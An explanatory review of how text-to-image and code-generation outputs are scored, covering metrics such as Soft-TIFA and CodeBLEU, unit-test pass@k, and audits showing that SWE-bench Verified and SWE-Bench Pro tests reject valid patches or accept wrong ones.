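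People checked each atom on half of the prompts. The best model, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of the atoms right but met all the requirements in only 35.8% of its pictures. This is close to the 38% average expected if errors were independent and each atom had an 85.3% chance of being right. The expected rate would be 62% for prompts with three atoms and 20% for those with ten.

To score pictures automatically, Kamath and colleagues developed Soft-TIFA. A program writes one question per atom from templates, so it can't leave out part of the prompt, and a vision-language model gives the probability $p_i$ of each correct answer. For whole prompts, the score is the geometric mean over the $N$ atoms:

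$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

Soft-TIFA gave a valid picture a higher score than an invalid one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. But it is lenient, because taking the $N$th root softens the effect of a failure. A picture that gets 0.95 on nine atoms and 0.05 on the tenth is almost certainly invalid, but it scores 0.71. For all eight models, the average Soft-TIFA score was higher than the share of pictures that people accepted. Gemini, for example, scored 44.6%, but people accepted only 31.0% of its pictures. Soft-TIFA ranked the models in the same order as people did, except for Flux.

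The scores are also noisy. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that with one picture per prompt, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points for one model and 2.4 for another. Averaging over four pictures per prompt halves these deviations.

Question-based checkers can go out of date too. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three vision-language models released between August 2024 and September 2025. With each one, the scores matched people's judgments well on pictures from image models older than the vision-language model, but less well on pictures from newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people fell less, perhaps because small questions are easier to answer about unfamiliar pictures. It still gave lower scores than people did for actions such as "chasing".

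Mun and colleagues found EPIC's own checker, which mostly combines a newer detector with separate tools for attributes and depth, to be similarly strict. They compared 1,000 of its decisions with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. When the checker confirmed a requirement, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict 92% of the time. But the checker confirmed only 62% of the requirements that GPT-5.6 Sol marked as met, and only 37% of those involving actions. This matters less in EPIC than in a benchmark, because a wrong rejection in EPIC usually just leads to another attempt.

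With this checker, EPIC raised the Soft-TIFA score of the image model FLUX.2-Klein from 34% to 71%. EPIC and Soft-TIFA both use models from the Qwen3-VL family, and *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), a survey, warns that shared biases can inflate scores when one family of models both generates and judges. But when Mun and colleagues replaced EPIC's separate tools with a Qwen3-VL model, the score fell to 64%, so relying more on the judge's family did not raise it.

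The human evidence is weaker. Volunteers compared EPIC's pictures with those of four alternatives, including plain FLUX.2-Klein, on 200 prompts from the DrawBench benchmark, and showed no significant preference for either side in quality or in how well the pictures matched the prompts. EPIC's lists of requirements were complete for 98% of the GenEval 2 prompts but only 74% of the DrawBench prompts, which may explain part of the difference. Prompts built from templates are easy to check, and a system that does well on them may gain much less on the prompts that people write.

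### Meeting every requirement at once

In their survey *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh argue that image models do well on single requirements but fail when prompts combine them, and that common scores reward plausible pictures over ones that meet the requirements. In *InfoSceneBench*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested combined requirements on information-dense pictures such as posters, receipts and technical diagrams. A receipt with legible text, for example, is still wrong if the prices are next to the wrong products.

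Xu and colleagues score pictures without a reference image. Before looking at any pictures, they used language models to list the text each picture must contain and to write 15 questions about its attributes (such as colours), its layout, and whether its information makes sense together. A text-recognition program compares the text in the picture with the list, and a vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers the questions. Gemini also rates the picture against the full prompt in those three areas and on its text. The final score in each area, from 0 to 100, is the average of this rating and the result from the text comparison or the questions.

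Xu and colleagues generated pictures for 281 prompts with 16 image models or model versions, and counted a score of 90 or more as a pass. Of the 1,057 pictures that passed on text, 519 failed in at least one other area. The best model, GPT Image 2, averaged 93.6, but only 157 of its 281 pictures passed in all four areas. Of the 197 that passed on text, 40 failed elsewhere. A model can therefore do badly even on a test that accepts any poster that meets the request, however different it is from what a designer would have made.

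The failure rate depends on the threshold, though, and 90 is strict enough that one wrong label can fail a picture most people would accept. Each area other than text has five questions, so a picture that completely fails one and gets full marks on the others scores 80 for the questions. It then needs 100 from the overall rating to reach 90.

Xu and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of 385 pictures and found a rank correlation of 0.86. This supports the overall scores, but it doesn't show that people would use the same threshold for passing. Gemini could also favour pictures from its own family of models, a risk noted in the survey. Any such bias wasn't enough to put Gemini 3 Pro Image near the top, as it came ninth of the 16.

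## What does the evidence from code generation show?

A detector or vision-language model can misjudge a valid picture, so it is hard to measure an image score's errors without first deciding which judgement to trust. This is less of a problem for code, because a program can be tested by running it. A function that returns the right result for every input is correct, even if it barely resembles the reference solution. Code therefore gives a clearer test than images of whether similarity to a reference indicates correctness.

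### One wrong token

Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list called `xs`, and the reference is `return max(xs)`. A scoring program splits this line into five tokens, the smallest units of a programming language: `return`, `max`, `(`, `xs` and `)`. It splits the generated program the same way and computes the IoU of the two sets of tokens, which is the number of distinct tokens the programs share divided by the number that occur in either.

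One generator writes `return sorted(xs)[-1]`, which correctly returns the largest number by sorting the list from smallest to largest and taking the last item. It shares 4 tokens with the reference, out of 10 that occur in either program, so it scores 0.40. Another generator writes `return min(xs)`, which returns the smallest number. It shares 4 tokens out of 6 and scores 0.67. BLEU limited to single tokens and pairs also ranks the wrong program higher, with 0.63 against 0.33 for the correct one. Running all three programs on the list 3, 9, 4 reveals the error, since the reference and the `sorted` program return 9 and the `min` program returns 3.

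The low score for `sorted` has the same cause as the mean IoU of 0 for the swapped dog and cat. The high score for `min` is a different problem that rarely arises with boxes. Moving a box by one pixel hardly changes a layout, so a layout with a near-perfect IoU is almost certainly valid. But changing one token can reverse what a program does, so even a very high overlap is weak evidence that a program works.

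### From matching to running

In 2021, researchers still mostly scored generated code by comparing it with a reference. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that no such comparison can account for all the programs that do the same thing as the reference. To test Codex, an OpenAI language model trained further on public code from GitHub, they built HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. People wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones. Each problem has a function's name and inputs, a description of what the function should do, a reference solution, and an average of 7.7 unit tests, which run the function on fixed inputs and check the results. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for its problem.

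HumanEval has both reference solutions and tests, so Chen and colleagues could check whether BLEU scores reflected correctness. They computed the BLEU score of every program the largest Codex model had written, then compared the programs that passed the tests with those that failed. Their scores overlapped heavily in the four randomly chosen problems they plotted, and wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. They concluded that a higher BLEU score may not mean more correct programs.

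Unit tests were not a new way to score generators, as researchers had already used them for translating code and pseudocode. Chen and colleagues also took over a score from that work, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of $k$ generated programs passes. To estimate it, they generated $n=200$ programs per problem, counted the number $c$ that passed, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

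The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ programs that contain no correct program. If 10 of the 200 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.05 and pass@10 is 0.41.

Pass@k is best-of-k scoring that uses tests instead of a reference. Any valid program counts, so extra tries only help a generator that sometimes gets the problem wrong. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one try and 70.2% with a hundred. But a user without tests can't tell which of the hundred programs to keep. A version of Codex with further training had a pass@100 of 77.5%, but it solved only 44.5% of the problems when judged on the one program it gave the highest average probability per token.

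The best temperature also depended on $k$. For one of the smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because only pass@100 benefits from varied attempts. Pass@1 doesn't penalise variety, though, since any correct program gets full marks.

HumanEval's 2021 scores are outdated, but its method of testing generated code by running it became standard. SWE-bench, for example, runs a software project's own tests on a model's changes, although such tests can reject correct programs.

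### What CodeBLEU adds

Tests take work to write, and running code requires the right compiler and libraries for each language. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, therefore tried to improve the comparison with the reference instead. CodeBLEU is a weighted average of four scores, usually with equal weights:

- **BLEU**, computed on tokens.
- **Weighted BLEU**, which counts single tokens but gives the language's keywords, such as `return`, five times the weight of the others.
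- **Syntax match.** A parser turns each program into a tree, for example a return statement that contains a function call. The score is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the output, ignoring the names of variables and functions.
- **Data-flow match.** The scoring program lists where each variable gets its value. The score is the share of these links in the reference that also occur in the output.

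These additions fix some of BLEU's errors. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the output differs from the reference only in a variable name. It scores 75.7 out of 100 on BLEU and 88.0 on CodeBLEU. In another, a function meant to return the mean of a list returns the wrong variable. Its BLEU score is 95.5 and the syntax trees match perfectly, but the data flow differs.

CodeBLEU's syntax and data-flow scores would still be perfect for the incorrect `return min(xs)`. Its syntax tree is identical to that of `return max(xs)` once the names are removed, and inside a complete function the list passes through both in the same way. The correct `sorted` program would lose points because its tree is different.

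Ren and colleagues validated CodeBLEU on three tasks: writing Java from a description, translating Java into C#, and repairing faulty Java functions. Ten programmers rated outputs for 50 inputs per task from 1 to 5. For each metric, the table shows the correlation between the systems' average scores and their average ratings.

| Score | Writing code | Translating code | Repairing code |
|---|---|---|---|
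| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| Exact match with the reference | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |

CodeBLEU correlated better than BLEU with programmers' ratings on every task, but each correlation is based on only three or four systems, and even BLEU's correlations were above 0.92. With so few systems, any score that rises from the worst to the best will correlate strongly. The correlations also don't show whether CodeBLEU can tell a correct program from a wrong one. Exact match's correlation of 0.999 on bug repair fits the pattern from layouts. Ren and colleagues explain that a small bug usually has only one repair, so the programmers were also judging against a single right answer.

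BLEU scores relate to quality very differently on different tasks. The weakest repair system had a BLEU score of 90 but an average rating of only 1.4, and 3% of its outputs matched the reference exactly. The best system for writing code from descriptions had a BLEU score of 26 but a rating of 3.1. A faulty function and its repaired version are nearly the same text, so a repair system can share almost every token with the reference and still leave the bug in place.

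### Broken copies that score 0.97

Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, tested the two errors from the `max` example on many programs. They used 100 pairs made up of a Python program and a faster version of it, and 100 pairs made up of a program and a copy broken by a small edit. A tool made the edits, and they kept only copies whose output differed from the original's on all 1,000 test inputs. They repeated the experiment ten times with new pairs.

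CodeBLEU averaged 0.49 for the equivalent pairs and 0.97 for the broken copies. Three other scores also rated the broken copies higher, including CodeScore, which was trained to predict the results of running code. It gave 0.59 to the equivalent pairs and 0.98 to the broken copies.

Dristi and Dwyer designed these pairs to be hard, so the result doesn't show how often a real generator produces such near copies. When the non-equivalent pairs were solutions to different problems, CodeBLEU averaged only 0.17. CodeBLEU can therefore distinguish programs that solve different problems, but it is poor at distinguishing a working solution from a slightly broken one. This weakness may be partly fixable, since adding pairs like these to CodeScore's training data cut its average error on unseen pairs from 0.46 to as little as 0.07.

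### What programmers think of the same code

*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues, 2022) compared automatic scores with human grades for five models. The models answered 472 programming questions from Stack Overflow, mostly with a single line of Python. Sixteen programmers graded the answers from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem), without knowing which model or person had written them. Each generated answer received about 4.5 grades on average. The table shows the results on a scale from 0 to 100. ChrF compares short sequences of characters instead of tokens, and tranX is a family of models that other researchers had trained on this collection.

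| Model | BLEU | CodeBLEU | ChrF | Human grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.4 | 31.0 | 17.5 | 8.7 |
| tranX | 28.6 | 33.0 | 28.3 | 26.7 |
| tranX, with extra training data | 31.5 | 34.1 | 31.1 | 35.2 |
| tranX, also choosing among several outputs | 33.1 | 34.3 | 32.7 | 40.1 |
| Codex | 33.0 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.9 |

Codex and the best tranX model have about the same BLEU score, but the programmers graded Codex almost 20 points higher. A likely reason is that tranX was trained on thousands of answers from the same collection, while Codex was given only three examples in its prompt. If so, tranX could write answers in the style of the references, much as the parse-then-place layout model had learned how its collection's pages usually look. CodeBLEU put Codex ahead but gave the first four models nearly the same score, although their human grades ranged from 9 to 40.

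Five models are too few for firm conclusions, so Evtikhiev and colleagues created more by replacing up to 30% of a model's answers with better or worse ones from other models. They compared the 81 resulting models in pairs. BLEU differed from the programmers' judgments on 18% of the pairs, CodeBLEU on 17% and ChrF on 8%. When one model had a statistically significant BLEU lead of 5 to 10 points, the programmers disagreed 12% of the time, but they almost never disagreed when the lead was above 10 points.

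These percentages are less reliable than the table because all 81 models recombine the same graded answers. CodeBLEU also has little structure to compare in one-line programs, and the programmers graded how helpful each answer looked, without running it.

### Raising CodeBLEU by renaming variables

A developer can raise CodeBLEU a lot without making the code more correct. Liu, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation*, asked ChatGPT to write Java methods from descriptions. The people who compiled the references had removed all comments and named every method "function" and its inputs "arg0", "arg1" and so on. On 100 sample problems, telling ChatGPT to follow these conventions raised CodeBLEU from 25 to 36, although names and comments don't affect what a method does. Telling it which other methods the reference called, and whether the reference handled errors,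 raised CodeBLEU to 47.

On the full test set, the best prompt reached a CodeBLEU score of 50.2. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of the generated methods and found that only 31 did the same thing as the reference. When they had ChatGPT translate C# into Java, CodeBLEU was slightly lower, at 48.8, but 59 of 100 translations did the same thing as the reference.

Some of the 69 methods that differed may still have been valid. The descriptions came from programmers' comments and were often vague. In one case, the task was to return the "namespace" of a messaging standard, and the reference returns a variable called `namespaceURI`, which nobody could deduce from the description. A translation task avoids this problem because the original program determines what the output must do.

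### Correctness by checksum

*Beyond BLEU* (Näumann, Keidel and colleagues, 2026) measures both similarity and correctness for decompilers, which translate a compiled program (a list of machine instructions) back into a higher-level language. Correctness is unusually well defined for this task, as the translation must behave exactly like the original program.

Näumann and colleagues generated 1,024 test programs with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs for testing compilers. Each program combines the values it computes along the way into one number, a checksum, so an error almost anywhere in the calculation is likely to change the checksum. They compiled each program twice, once without optimisation and once with heavy optimisation, which lets the compiler rearrange the program to make it faster. A decompiler translated the compiled versions into LLVM code, an intermediate language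 that compilers use. They then compiled and ran each translation and compared its checksum with the original's.

LLM Compiler, a language model from Meta, translated 338 of the 1,024 programs correctly without optimisation (33%) and 643 with it (63%). Two conventional decompilers translated none correctly. To measure similarity, Näumann and colleagues compiled the model's translations back into machine instructions and compared them with the originals. They could do this only for the translations that compiled, 566 without optimisation and 919 with it. In the table, BLEU-1 counts single tokens, and BLEU-4, the usual version, counts sequences of up to four tokens.

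| Compiled version | Score | Average, correct | Average, failing | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | BLEU-1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | −0.13 |
| Not optimised | BLEU-4 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| Not optimised | CodeBLEU | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heavily optimised | BLEU-1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Heavily optimised | BLEU-4 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Heavily optimised | CodeBLEU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

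A correlation of 1 would mean that the score separates correct translations from failing ones perfectly, and 0 that it doesn't help at all. Without optimisation, failing translations had slightly higher BLEU-1 similarity to the originals than correct ones did. The highest correlation, CodeBLEU's 0.35, means that similarity accounts for about 12% of the variation in correctness, which is too little to judge a single translation by.

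Both errors from the `max` example can occur here. A compiler may turn a correct translation into different, faster instructions, which lowers its similarity. A decompiler may misread an instruction that computes a memory address as one that loads the value stored there. The rest of the text can then match almost perfectly even though the program does something else.

The correlations come from a single run of one model, since neither conventional decompiler produced a correct translation. Most benchmarks compare a model's code directly with a reference, but this one compares what a compiler produced from that code, which removes some differences (such as variable names) and adds others. Leaving out translations that didn't compile may also have lowered the correlations, because those might have been the least similar to the originals. Random C programs also look little like code that people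 write. The result shows that similarity can be almost useless for telling correct code from incorrect code, but the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks.

### Can similarity still rank models?

A score that fails on single programs might still rank models correctly, as BLEU did for translation systems. In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) compared 23 language models on writing Java programs for 115 problems in which several threads run at the same time. Errors in such programs may appear only when the threads take turns in certain orders, so ordinary tests can miss them. Huang and colleagues therefore used a model checker, which works through the possible orders up to a set limit. They inspected 115 of the programs that had passed and found that 106 were correct.

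The four models with the highest pass rates, led by GPT-5 at 77%, also had the four highest CodeBLEU scores. Across all 23 models, the published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.64 between pass rate and CodeBLEU. But there are large exceptions, such as the small model Zephyr, which passed on 3.5% of the problems and scored 0.531, while Llama 3.3 passed on 49.6% and scored 0.514. Almost all the scores fell between 0.40 and 0.58, a narrow range for models whose pass rates ran from 3% to 77%. Huang and colleagues used only the syntax and data-flow parts of CodeBLEU, so the parts that compare tokens did not cause these results.

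*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested six models in five programming languages and found a similar broad agreement across problems of different difficulty, with both correctness and closeness to valid solutions falling sharply as the problems got harder. It uses similarity to measure how close a failed program came to a solution, which pass@k can't do.

Evtikhiev and colleagues make the same case with the task of removing empty entries (`None`) from a Python dictionary. One answer filters the dictionary but has an extra bracket, and another just lists all the values. Both fail every test, but a programmer could repair the first in seconds. A score for similarity to a reference can reflect this difference, but it would also be high for a nearly perfect copy with an error that is hard to find.

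Dristi and Dwyer found 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU for evaluation, but it is now often a secondary score. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) uses pass@k as its main measure and reports CodeBLEU alongside it, because similarity can vary even among correct programs. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of the research, found that the most common measure of code quality was whether the code works. Researchers also use test results to judge new scores. *MATCH* (2025), for example, reports how well its score agrees with HumanEval test results in four programming languages.

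A language model can judge code without running it or comparing it to a reference, but the code's appearance still influences the judgment. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) altered superficial features of programs but not what they did, and the accuracy of every judge model it tested changed.

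## Can unit tests also reject correct programs?

A unit test checks what a program does, so it should accept every valid program, however different the code looks. But a test can also enforce a choice that the reference made and the description left open. For example, suppose the description asks for "a function that returns the second-largest number in a list". If the reference ignores duplicates, a test based on it may expect 3 for the list 5, 5, 3. A program that counts duplicates and returns 5 then fails, even though it fits the description equally well.

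Unit tests are less likely to reject correct programs when the same people write a benchmark's descriptions and tests, as with HumanEval, than when they take the tests from somewhere else.

### Tests written for one fix

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, takes its 2,294 tasks and their tests from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with an issue, which is a bug report or request that someone posted about the project. A developer fixed the issue with a code change, called a patch, and submitted tests with it. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes its own patch without seeing the tests.

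The scoring program then runs two sets of tests. The first set failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, so it shows whether the patch solves the problem. The second set passed both before and after, so it shows whether the patch breaks anything else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes both sets. The program never compares the patch with the developer's reference fix, but the developer wrote the new tests to confirm that fix, not to accept every other valid fix.

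OpenAI noticed that some SWE-bench tests were unfair. In 2024 it had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and published 500 tasks that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified.

Even these 500 include tests that only the reference is likely to pass. One task concerns pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes and accompanies the Python code checker pylint. Pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The person who reported this wanted the diagram to show "something like" `a : String` for a variable `a` whose hint marks it as text.

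The developer who fixed the issue wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, and the new test file imports that function by name. If the function doesn't exist, the import fails before any test runs, and all the tests in the file fail. A model can therefore make pyreverse draw the right diagram and still fail because it gave its helper function another name or didn't write one. On this point the test is stricter than CodeBLEU, whose syntax match ignores function names.

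Other tests require a specific value that the issue leaves open. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task about Django, a toolkit for building websites. A date selector crashed if someone submitted a very large year, month or day. The issue doesn't specify what the selector should return, but the test accepts only the text "0-0-0". A patch that returns the submitted values, as the selector already did for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

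Unit tests can also reject a correct program by checking behavior that the task description doesn't mention. In a task about SymPy, a mathematics library, the developer's patch fixed three separate problems with one function. The tests cover all three, but the description given to the model covers only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

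### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. OpenAI published the results in February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

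The engineers found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests were too narrow because they enforced implementation details, like the name `get_annotation`. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had various problems.

OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason a model fails, so these rates don't apply to all 500 tasks. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

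Aggarwal and Hu estimated the rate for the whole benchmark. They had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and decide whether every reasonable correct patch would pass. A task counted as overspecified if both models thought that some would fail, and 23% of the 500 tasks did. On tasks with a known answer, the pair caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. At these error rates, missed tasks and false alarms would roughly cancel out, although the rates were measured on clear cases.

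To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the tests of the flagged tasks so that they no longer required unstated details. They then ran the rewritten tests on 2,186 patches from the 30 best submissions, all of which had failed only the tests for the fix itself, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so for comparison they also loosened tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed.

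The 61% must therefore include some wrong patches. Most of the newly accepted patches in the comparison group came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected a few patches from each, and in four of the tasks these patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. If all the newly accepted patches for flagged tasks were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 submissions would change rank.

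Overspecified tests affect some models less than others, because a model that remembers the reference can pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference patch or specific wording from the description for some tasks.

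### The same problem in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects, written in Python, Go, and JavaScript or TypeScript. People added requirements and interface details to each task description, so the tests should check fewer unstated details. Within eight months, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

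In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents examined the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

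The audit sorted the flaws into four categories. The first two examples in the table are the pylint and SymPy tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The other two come from a later repair of SWE-Bench Pro, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026).

| Flaw | Example | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests import `get_annotation`, a name that the issue doesn't mention | Valid patches fail |
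| Underspecified description | The tests cover three problems, but the description covers one | Valid patches fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only how a cache handles errors, so a cache that stores nothing passes | Invalid patches pass |
| Misleading description | The description specifies one type of input, and the test supplies another | Patches that follow the description fail |

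The 30% includes tasks whose low-coverage tests make them too easy, so it is not an estimate of how often the tests reject valid patches. Low coverage was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. The LessWrong post *swe bench pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 35% of the 731 tasks as overspecified, but false alarms could not be measured because there were no Pro tasks known to be fine.

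### Patches that pass and are wrong

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied 877 patches, generated by three systems, that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developer changed for the fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model write new tests designed to pass with the reference and fail with the model's patch, or the reverse. With these tests, they found that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the reference. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51.

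The undecided cases show that a patch isn't necessarily wrong just because it behaves differently from the reference. One issue was about a crash when saving a figure from the plotting library Matplotlib. The model's patch removes the object that caused the crash from the saved figure, so the object is missing when the figure is loaded again. The reference patch keeps it accessible. The issue doesn't specify whether the object is needed after loading, so both patches might be valid. Counting only the clearly wrong patches, Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of passing patches were incorrect and that the systems' scores were about 6 points too high.

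*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect with stronger tests. GPT-5 wrote additional tests for the code that each fix affects. It also wrote patches that passed the existing tests but contained a deliberate mistake, and then tests to catch the mistake. The 30 best submissions had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading system's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

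In one example from Yu and colleagues, Django had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret". Twenty-five patches passed it but would crash on a password stored as a number, because they didn't convert it to text. The new test catches this. It is fair only if a competent developer should expect a numeric password, which the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention.

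### Stricter tests can reject more valid patches

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, reviewed 33 studies and audits of how researchers decide whether a patch is correct. They distinguish two errors, accepting an invalid patch and rejecting a valid one. If a patch must pass every test to be accepted, adding a test cannot increase the number of accepted patches, but it may exclude invalid patches, valid ones, or both.

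Wu and colleagues also cite *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019), in which Wang, Wen and colleagues found that 45 of 177 correct patches differed in syntax from the developer's patches, and some changed a different place in the code. A score that required an exact match would have rejected about a quarter of the correct patches.

Yu and colleagues tried to keep their new tests independent of the reference. GPT-5 searched for tests that were too specific to the reference, such as those requiring an exact error message, and made them more general. The system also generated patches that did the same thing as the reference in a different way, and it loosened any test that rejected one. Yu and colleagues then inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 with new tests that were still tied to the reference's particular behaviour. They revised or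 removed these tests before computing the 19.8%. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%.

The 53 tasks are 10.6% of the benchmark, and Yu and colleagues call this percentage the false-negative rate. Wu and colleagues point out that it is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject. Measuring that second share requires a set of patches that people have already judged valid.

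The effect of both errors on a score is easy to calculate. Suppose a share $q$ of a model's patches is valid, and the tests reject a share $r$ of the valid patches and accept a share $a$ of the invalid ones. The model's pass rate is

$$q(1-r)+(1-q)\,a$$

Suppose the tests reject 10% of correct patches ($r = 0.1$) and accept 25% of incorrect ones ($a = 0.25$). A model that is right 70% of the time then passes on 70.5% of the tasks. This score is almost exactly right, although the tests misjudge 14.5% of the patches. A model that is right 90% of the time passes on 83.5%, so a true lead of 20 points is measured as 13. A perfect model would score 90%.

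False rejections also matter more as models improve, because there are more valid patches to reject and fewer invalid ones to accept. When 70% of patches are valid, the two errors are about equally common, with 7 false rejections and 7.5 false acceptances per 100 patches. When 90% are valid, there are 9 false rejections and only 2.5 false acceptances. GenEval's errors followed a similar pattern and lowered the scores of the newest image models the most. Real tests' error rates vary by task, and a test such as pylint's can reject almost every valid patch by a model that hasn't seen the reference.

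### Making a test independent of the reference

Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the description passes and every other solution fails. To come close to this, a test must call only functions that already exist or that the description names, and check only results that the description determines. For the pylint task, the test could run pyreverse on a small class and check the resulting diagram. Since the reporter wanted "something like" `a : String`, the test should probably also accept `a : str`. A test for the second-largest number should either accept both 5 and 3 for the list 5, 5, 3 or leave that list out.

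An overspecified test can be repaired by loosening the test or by adding the missing requirement to the description. Loosening the test may let wrong patches through. One of Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests accepts any absolute file path that contains the name pylint, so even `/tmp/pylint` would pass. Adding the requirement makes the grading fair, but it also leaves the model fewer choices, as did the layout request that specified coordinates for the dog and the cat.

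Dan and colleagues mostly edited task descriptions and left the hidden tests unchanged. One task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. If the program couldn't read an application's name, the test required "Sample", while models reasonably returned the folder name, "Sample.app". After they added to the description that the program should remove ".app", all five systems they compared solved the task, which none had solved before. They dropped tasks whose tests checked how the developer had happened to write the fix, because describing that would have given away the solution.

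A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference, wrote a program from the edited description, and the edit was kept only if that program passed the hidden tests. This shows that someone can pass without knowing the reference, but not that every valid program would pass. Testing several different valid solutions would give stronger evidence but take more work.

Repairing the tasks took a lot of work. Dan and colleagues employed 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, 141 of them mainly because the tests required something that the description didn't state. Another 247 had problems with the grading setup. Of the 642 tasks that remained, the best of the 11 systems, Claude Opus 5, solved 99.4% and the weakest solved 87.2%.

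Users of a benchmark rarely know how much of this work its maintainers have done. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements its tests assume, and a second score on any cleaned-up subset of tasks.

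## How far can human judgement of constraint satisfaction be trusted?

People judged most of the automatic checkers described so far. Kamath and colleagues measured GenEval's errors against a human majority, and engineers decided which SWE-bench tasks were broken. These judgements are reliable only if people agree on what counts as correct, and how well they agree depends a lot on the question they are asked.

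### Meeting the request and being liked

Given a picture for "a dog beside a cat", a judge can say whether it contains a dog, whether it contains a cat, and whether the two are next to each other. These questions measure constraint satisfaction. A judge can also choose which of two such pictures they prefer, but that choice depends partly on colour, style and polish, and they can make it even if both pictures are wrong.

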